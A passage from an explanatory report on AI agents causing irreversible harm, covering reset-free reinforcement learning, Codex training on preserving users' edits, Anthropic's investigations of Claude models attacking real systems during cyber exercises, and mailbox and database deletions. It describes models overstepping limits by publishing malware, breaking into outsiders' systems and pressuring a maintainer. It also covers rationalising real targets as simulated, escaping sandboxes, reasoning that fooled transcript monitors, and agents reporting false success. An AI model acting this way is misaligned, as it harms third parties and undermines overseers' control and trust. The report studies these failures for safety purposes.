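Without frequent resets, the standard method mostly failed, and none of the special methods learned to insert the peg. Sharma and colleagues found that resets had kept agents close to the usual starting and goal positions, while agents without resets drifted into corners or got stuck. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in a simple simulated world, where an agent trained with resets solved 12% of salad-making tasks and one trained without them solved none.

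Training with few resets is hard partly because an agent has to undo a task before it can practise it again. Sharma and colleagues varied the time between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps for two simulated animals. A running cheetah did worse with fewer resets, but changing how the program estimated future rewards fixed this. The same change didn't help a fish that had to reach a target, because the fish had to swim away from the target before it could practise reaching it again.

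One result suggests that resets leave agents badly prepared for a system in use. Sharma and colleagues started the mug-moving agents from random positions instead of the usual ones. Scores fell by 37.4% for the agent trained with frequent resets, 14.3% for the agent with a second policy, and 2% for the VaPRL agent. A coding agent that has always started from a clean project might similarly struggle with one full of half-finished work. But the result comes from a single task, and it measures how well the agents cope with unfamiliar states, not how much damage they do.

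### Recognising an action with no way back

Another approach keeps the resets and teaches the agent to recognise irreversible actions. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which of two moments in a recording came first. If a vase is always whole in the earlier moment and broken in the later one, the order is easy to predict, and something irreversible probably happened in between. If a door is sometimes open first and sometimes closed first, the order is hard to predict, so opening the door is probably reversible. The method doesn't need people to label actions as irreversible or write rules for specific objects.

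They used these guesses in two ways. During exploration, the agent got a lower reward for actions that seemed irreversible. In a stricter version for control, the program rejected such actions. In a test called Turf, an agent had to reach a goal and could spoil the grass on the way. Its reward didn't depend on the grass, and the standard agent didn't avoid spoiling it. The agent with the stricter version spoiled none, even during training. Unlike in the disk example, the agent avoided damage that its reward didn't count.

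The method can go wrong when the recordings don't show what is possible. If no agent in the recordings restored a file from the trash, deletion would look irreversible even though one click reverses it. That mistake only makes the agent too cautious. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the fixed time window, which can miss a return that takes many steps, and the use of a single cut-off for every kind of action. It instead keeps a running estimate of how often the agent actually returns to an earlier state, and adds an explicit rollback.

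Other work has tried to make training without resets more practical. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) narrowed the gap between training without resets and training with them on EARL's door task. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains an agent to recognise when it is probably stuck and to ask a person for help only then.

### Agents that got stuck for good

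Training without resets does not necessarily produce careful agents. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested what happens as mistakes become harder to recover from. In one task, a simulated robot arm moves an object to a target on a table. As the target was moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero for agents trained with them. When a shelf was added to catch falling objects within the arm's reach, no agent got stuck, although just as many objects left the table. The agents had therefore been getting stuck because they could not recover fallen objects, not because the task was difficult.

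A short calculation explains why. If $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the chance of an irreversible mistake at step $\tau$, the chance of having avoided one for $t$ steps is

$$\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} (1-\varepsilon_\tau)$$

If an agent without resets has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck at each step, the probability that it has not yet got stuck is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. An agent that is reset every 100 steps has at most a 10% chance of ending any one episode stuck, and the reset then frees it. The agent without resets stops learning at its first serious mistake, so it has little chance to learn from that mistake.

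The zero for agents with resets is weaker evidence that they learned caution, because a reset takes an agent out of trouble whether or not it has learned anything. In a walking task with joints that could burn out, the reset came before the joint failed. Methods designed to avoid or undo mistakes, including those in *Leave no Trace* and *Learning to Undo*, also got stuck more often as recovery became harder.

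Shaik and Venkataraman built a safeguard that intervenes when recovery looks unlikely. In a simple navigation task with a small trap, it cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. In a harder version of the robot arm task, it predicted falls very accurately but couldn't prevent them, because by then the object was already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of it. At the most dangerous setting, 95% of runs ended in a fall with or without the safeguard.

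These experiments used simulated robots and small grid worlds, and most are several years old. Their agents began with little or no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model can often tell from a command's name that it deletes data. The experiments show how resets can affect learning, but measuring any such effect in today's agents requires testing them.

### Training Codex to leave a user's edits alone

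OpenAI has trained the models in Codex, its coding agent, to avoid destroying data. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. An agent asked to "clean the folder" can run a command that deletes everything in it, and a request to "reset the branch" can lead it to discard unsaved work.

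OpenAI therefore added a second model to the reinforcement learning to act as the user. During the episode, this model made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent got a positive reward if it didn't revert them.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model. For the one after that, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds a change outside training. New instructions in the Codex command-line program tell the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before it goes on. OpenAI measured how well each model preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions, with 1 as the best possible score:

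| Model | System card | Score | What OpenAI reports adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | Simulated user with conflicting edits |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | Same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | Same training, plus instructions to ask about conflicts |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.86 | Training to revert only the agent's own changes |
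| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | Same kind of training |

The failure rate fell from 34% to 10% over these versions. It is unclear how much of this came from the new training, because each model also differs from the previous one in other ways. The score had already risen from 0.66 to 0.70 before the first model for which OpenAI describes the simulated user. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, coincided with the new instructions, but the card doesn't separate their effect from the effect of a better model.

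The improvement was narrow at first and did not carry over to OpenAI's harder test, in which the agent must revert only its own changes. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.09 for reverting its own work perfectly and 0.18 for preserving the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.01 and 0.08, although it had done much better on the standard test. It had got better at leaving the user's edits alone while it worked, but not at telling its own changes from the user's afterwards.

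OpenAI then trained agents on this too, using simulated user work that the agent had to recognise as not its own. Both scores rose with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5. The gains seem to have come when OpenAI trained for the specific situation. So an agent that has learned to protect a user's edits may not have learned to protect a customer's booking.

Later events are also a reason for caution about the standard score. In July 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects such cases. In one, the model wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up. In another, a production database was lost after the model, unprompted, ran "destructive integration tests", which are normal on a database that will be reset afterwards.

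A few user reports can't establish whether this is a habit from training. The agent might have mistaken the production database for a test copy, rather than being indifferent to damage. Vaughan also points out that all the reported deletions happened with full access and no sandbox. That shows that a sandbox limits the damage, but not that the model behaves better inside one, since few people would report a deletion that a sandbox had blocked. OpenAI's response included more reinforcement learning against destructive actions and stricter checks on deletion commands.

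### Can a sandbox teach caution?

The Codex scores are evidence that resets are not to blame. A training program can inspect the sandbox at the end of an episode and deduct points for damage before resetting it. In the disk example, deducting 1 point for deleting files that weren't the agent's would leave 10 points for the temporary files and 9 for either of the other choices. This protects the colleague's photos, which training without resets failed to do. A strict comparison of end states, such as the one in Agent-Diff, could be used to calculate the deduction as easily as the score.

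Snapshots can help a trainer find out which actions are irreversible. Shaik and Venkataraman save the simulator's state after an action, search for a way back to the start, and then restore the saved state. Using this method, they labelled 44.9 million steps and found that 28.3% were irreversible. The search can miss a way back, so some of the steps labelled irreversible are probably reversible. The method also depends on restoring saved states, so it could not be used on a bank's live system.

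How large the deduction has to be depends on how often the check notices the damage. If a careless shortcut earns the agent an extra reward $g$, and the check catches the damage with probability $d$, the deduction $P$ outweighs the shortcut when

$$d \times P > g$$

If a shortcut is worth 0.05 and the check detects half of all lost files, any deduction above 0.1 is enough to discourage the shortcut. But if the check never detects a kind of damage, $d$ is zero and no deduction is large enough. An agent trained on the AppWorld tests that missed a duplicate payment request would have learned that duplicates carry no penalty. An email to the wrong customer also goes unpenalized unless the sandbox includes that customer or the check covers who received the message.

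An agent can avoid a very large deduction by doing nothing, so the reward for finishing the task has to be worth the risk of an honest mistake. Developers also have to decide whose losses count and how much, and a reset doesn't make that decision any easier or harder.

So the argument from episodic reward is sound, but it is mainly about what the reward doesn't measure. Resets make this omission easy to overlook, because a developer whose sandbox is clean every morning won't see any broken files.

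To separate the two causes, a developer could train four copies of the same model on the same tasks, two with resets and two in an environment that keeps its state. Only one copy in each pair would lose points for damage. All four would then do a series of jobs on a new system that is never reset, while the developer counts what each one breaks. If resets themselves teach carelessness, the copies trained with them should do more damage, even if they lost points for it in training. If leaving damage out of the reward matters more, both copies that lost points should do little damage.

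The published evidence doesn't include this comparison. OpenAI's scores compare successive models, and Froger and colleagues tested models without resets but didn't change how they were trained. Anthropic has searched its training data for a cause of incidents in which Claude models treated real systems as part of a test, but such a search can't show what the same model would have learned without resets. A small open-weight model and copies of ordinary business services would be enough for a first result from the four-way test.

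## Claude models that treated real systems as part of a test

The incidents that prompted Anthropic to search its training data happened between January and July 2026, while it was testing how well Claude models can attack computer systems. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they did have access, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed.

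Testers normally discard such an exercise when it ends. The open connection let the models act outside the recovery boundary, where no reset could undo anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in seven runs, each of which took roughly 10 to 34 hours:

| Model | Runs | What it did to outsiders | How it described them | How it ended |
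|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then got into a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files | Simulated, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped |
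| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

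Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 recorded runs, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. That search missed the fourth, which came to light in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

### How Anthropic revised its account

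On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the behaviour mainly to the false statement in the prompt. The models had wrongly, but "arguably reasonably", believed they were still in the exercise. Cyber exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that a model has left the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is roughly a model's failure to act as its developers and users intend. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped on its own.

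A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In the September assessment, Anthropic now thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated, and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

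Later experiments also made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted it from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

$$1-(1-0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

or 43%. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have continued much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

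The revision kept one part of the July account, Anthropic's view that none of this would have happened if somebody had properly closed off the internet connection.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the results. It has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but these are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the risk report itself, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) is about AI systems that speed up AI research.

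### Evidence that changed what Mythos 5 wrote

To find out why Mythos 5 had carried on, Anthropic's researchers used the record of the run as a kind of checkpoint. They took the record up to a chosen action, edited it, and let the model continue from there. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs, so nothing reached the internet.

The researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. They showed fresh copies of the model one tool output at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model was busy with a task.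 But even among the outputs on which the original took a position, it called fewer than 2% real.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had correctly written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then decided that it was probably on a simulated internet. One of its reasons was that the systems showed a date in 2026, but that date was correct.

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That share fell as the evidence accumulated, to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

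The model's answers also depended on who might read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tools detected an internal signal that the surroundings were real. The tools' output can include false details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

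### Evidence that changed what it did

The researchers then made the surroundings look more real, for instance by adding the details of genuine security certificates. Just before the model committed to the upload, this raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, with or without the new evidence. In one rerun, it wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed either way.

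A blunt one-line statement that the machine was a live host on the public internet, not a replica, worked much better. When the latest output included this line, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Real services don't send such lines. PyPI has no reason to tell visitors that it isn't a simulation, so someone running the test would have to add the line.

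A reminder of the task's limits also worked, and it worked best when it was recent. The researchers added a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing in the record, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern.

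All these reruns began partway through a run. When the record already contained harmful actions, the model may partly have been continuing them, so the reruns may overstate how hard it is to stop a model that starts without any in its record.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar result after its own incident. According to UK AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. This makes it less likely that the agents acted because they wrongly believed they were offline. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure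 its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to resume its task. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every rerun. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most reruns but continued in 3 of 25.

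The position of the information may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's result with the single line. Anthropic's line was in the newest tool output, immediately before the model's next decision, while AISI's edits were in a long summary of past work. Long-running agents depend on such summaries because their full history becomes too long to process. An instruction that remains only in a summary may influence the agent much less than it did when the user gave it.

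### Habit, momentum and permission

Models may treat real systems as part of a test out of habit. Much of their training takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Habit can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, since fresh copies with the same training recognised most of the evidence as real. Something in the run must have triggered the habit or added to it.

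The results suggest momentum, a tendency for the model to continue with whatever it is already doing. Its answers about real-world harm changed from mostly yes to almost always no while the prompt stayed the same, so the false statement in the prompt does not easily explain the change, even though the fresh copies had not seen that statement. The fading effect of the scope reminder also suggests momentum. When a summary replaced the model's history, its admissions of possible harm fell to almost nothing the first time and rose to about 40% the second.

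Momentum is probably strongest when a task is impossible and the agent has no way to stop. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, with the flag still on it. Anthropic reran the task from that point with an added command that let the model give up without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped it, and it went looking for other machines.

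Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation, because it usually identified its target as real. When the researchers asked whether it was dealing with a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to use the company's system, on the grounds that it could reach the system from the exercise and that the names matched. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

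They then reran its attack with different additions to the record:

| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Any contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration details of a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

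More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Evidence about permission made a large one.

Mistaking access for permission may be the more relevant error for agents that handle email, payments and bookings. Such an agent rarely has reason to doubt that the bank is real, but it has to work out whether access to an account means permission to make a particular payment, and it can't learn that from the bank's website. It could take a working saved card as permission, just as Opus 4.7 took being able to reach the company as permission.

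### What Anthropic found in the training

Anthropic's search of its training data found examples of similar reasoning, but no single source. In one training episode, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. No one was charged. Episodes in which the model excused bad behaviour in this way made up about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning. Many came from flawed tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

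This habit became rarer as training went on, whereas it should have become more common if the rewards had taught it. On the computer and website tasks where it was concentrated, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late. Milder kinds of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of all episodes. Comparing the models doesn't suggest a simple link between simulation excuses in training and later behavior. Opus 5 had a higher late rate of these excuses than Mythos 5, at 0.21%, but has behaved much better in later tests.

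These counts are evidence against the idea that training rewarded the excuse. They are less informative about a general expectation of being in a simulation, because they don't include cases where a model correctly assumes this and behaves well. Mythos 5 might also have had the habit before its reinforcement learning began.

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from environments in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting this and stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and one without, and released the version without them, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such environments. The average score for biased reasoning,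 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, whose training continued from the same point, scored 4.1.

Anthropic reports that it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with flaws that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI break-in, this model attacked the simulated victim in 38% of runs, while none of the eight regular Claude models Anthropic tested did so. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

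The Claude models were wrong about where they were or what they were allowed to do. Anthropic doesn't report that any of them counted on a reset, so these incidents don't test whether resets make agents careless, as the argument from episodic reward suggests they can. The research model came closest when it defended one step partly by saying the step was harmless and reversible.

### Replications in simulated environments

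Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation. In one set, a model gets a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set moved the problem to software engineering, data work and system administration, where the model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox:

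| Model | Severe harm in the cyber exercise, 150 runs | Tried to leave the sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out for its poor result in the cyber exercise. Its successors did much better, though no better than several older models. The newer models improved more clearly in the other coding work. The second column also suggests that models are willing to cross a boundary even when their task isn't to attack something, as it is in cyber exercises. It doesn't show what the same models would do with a mailbox or a bank account.

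The percentages in the cyber exercise are probably too high for ordinary use, because another model ran each test and tried to bring out bad behaviour. In every harmful run by Mythos 5, the model treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake, and the newer models did severe harm only when they wrote that their environment was simulated. They were right in the replications, and an agent that harms an invented company because it has correctly worked out that the company is invented may still behave well towards a real one. But Mythos 5 had been just as ready to call the real internet a simulation, so the fact that it was right in the replications offers only limited reassurance.

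Reruns of the original incidents avoid part of this problem because they begin with records of real events. Anthropic replaced the original models with newer ones just before a harmful step. In Mythos 5's run, Opus 5 declined the next step every time and Mythos 5.1 declined it about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5 itself. In the research model's run, however, Opus 5 almost always took the next step.

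Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber exercises and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. These rates are lower than Anthropic's, at least partly because the test counts only one kind of harm, but Mythos 5 again had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to do this in 32% of runs, but that result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tool results were made up.

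The newer Claude models may also have done better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may do less harm than it would on a live service, whereas one that thinks its surroundings are fake may do more. A low attack rate doesn't always mean restraint either. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles.

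### Instructions and monitors

Some remedies are simple. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If testers wrongly claim that there is no internet access, the model may take a working connection as a sign that the internet is fake, whereas an instruction not to use it would still apply. Before starting a test, testers should also check that the task can be solved.

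The reminder of scope became much less effective within three turns, so an instruction at the start of a 30-hour run is unlikely to be enough. A harness could repeat the instruction just before any action that reaches an outside system. Anthropic's experiment suggests this would stop most such actions but not all, since one rerun in ten continued even when the reminder came last.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on Mythos 5's run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model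 hadn't written about the harm it was causing. An operator may therefore need to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

Checks that run before each action did better in two of the three incidents. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model can block risky actions, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have refused only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. In reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. New monitors that Anthropic built to detect attempts to leave a sandbox reliably caught all these behaviours.

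Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. But milder oversteps have occurred outside cyber exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The cases in that report had minimal impact, and some involved US government websites.

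## Agents moved from a test account or database to a live one

Agents have also caused damage when nobody had asked them to attack anything or told them they were in a simulation. In four widely reported cases between December 2025 and July 2026, an agent deleted something its user wanted to keep while tidying a mailbox or maintaining a database or cloud system.

### A real inbox after weeks on a small one

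Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it instructions through WhatsApp. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy" inbox, which held email that didn't matter much. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox too, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to.

Yue, in posts reproduced by Willison (2026), blames the size of the real inbox. When a long session fills the model's context (the text it can process at once), the harness replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. The toy inbox had apparently never filled the context, but the real one did, and Yue says the instruction to wait was lost in the compaction.

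The agent then ran commands to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, apart from messages on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent it four messages, one asking what it was doing and three telling it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down there. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, according to other users, the word "stop" by itself is a built-in OpenClaw command. Yue's messages "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" may not have triggered it.

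Yue could probably have recovered all of the mail. In *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes the agent as saying it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archiving takes a message out of the inbox without deleting it. The commands in Yue's screenshot were for Gmail, and Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says that users can recover messages from the trash for 30 days. Yue doesn't seem to have said whether she did. She would have had to separate the messages the agent trashed from any she had trashed herself, which is tedious but possible. Headlines about a wiped inbox therefore overstate the loss, unless the agent also ran a permanent deletion that the screenshot doesn't show.

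The cause is less certain than most accounts suggest. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she mentioned this one. If the summary kept that job and dropped the exception, the agent would have treated the new inbox like the others.

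When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. Her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence of what was in its context at 6 pm and does little to contradict the compaction explanation.

Yue said she had become overconfident because of the weeks on the toy inbox. Suppose she had used it on 20 days without a problem. If the chance of a failure was the same every day, she could be 95% confident that it was below about 14%, because

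$$0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$$

But this holds only for days like those on the toy inbox. If compaction never happened there, she never tested how the agent behaves after it, and another year of good days would not have tested it either. She could have triggered compaction by filling the toy inbox with several thousand old newsletters. That test needs no live service, and she could have repeated it with a resettable mailbox.

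The only safeguard was an instruction in the chat. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into its memory file, which survives compaction. Read-only access to the mail would have been a firmer protection, since the agent only had to make suggestions.

### PocketOS: a staging task and a live volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder had a coding agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. (Cursor is another company's product, although Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly states that Anthropic operates it.)

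In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane says the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. The agent searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The request deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

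Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, agrees that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the difference obvious. A token limited to staging should not have worked on the live volume. However, none of these narrower tokens is limited to a type of action, so Crane's complaint that a token for domains could also delete databases is still valid.

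PocketOS relied on written rules and on backups. One rule prohibited the agent from running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the database. Another rule, written in capitals, prohibited guessing. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

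The backups seemed to have gone too. They were stored in the volume they were supposed to restore, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. But Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Leib (2026) writes in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by 30 April both Crane and Railway were reporting that the data was back.

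Recovering the full database later could not undo Saturday's disruption. Rental companies had no record of people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the three-month-old copy, but Stripe kept billing them. When the complete database came back, somebody presumably had to merge it with what the rental companies had entered since Friday, because overwriting the current data would have erased those entries.

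Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. Railway has since added that window to the programming interface. Gmail has a similar difference between its app and its developer interface.

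The chief executive first replied that this should not have been possible and that Railway had "evals for this". Abdelwahab mentions such tests for Railway's own agent, which must also submit destructive changes for review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they covered a different agent from the one that deleted the data, and a route with more protection.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose a delay instead, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully, but somebody has to notice the problem within two days.

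### A live database in the slot for a disposable one

In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the live Supabase database of a personal website. The developer let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the opening of the developer's Reddit post, in which the developer says the loss happened within ten minutes of trying Claude Code.

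The agent wiped the live database without ever sending a command to delete anything. It used Prisma, a tool that manages migrations, which are changes to a database's structure. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma need a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma wipes it, replays all earlier migrations in it, and compares the result with the structure the developer wants. The agent ran this comparison with the live database's address in the field for the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

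The fullest retelling, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), reports that all 22 tables were affected. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with 21 page configurations, the users, their reviews and their likes. Prisma rebuilt the tables empty, except for two that it left out because the outdated migration files didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to do unplanned work on the site.

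The agent rightly stopped, checked the damage and told the developer directly that it had destroyed the database. But in Li's tests of duplicate payments, agents mostly reported success.

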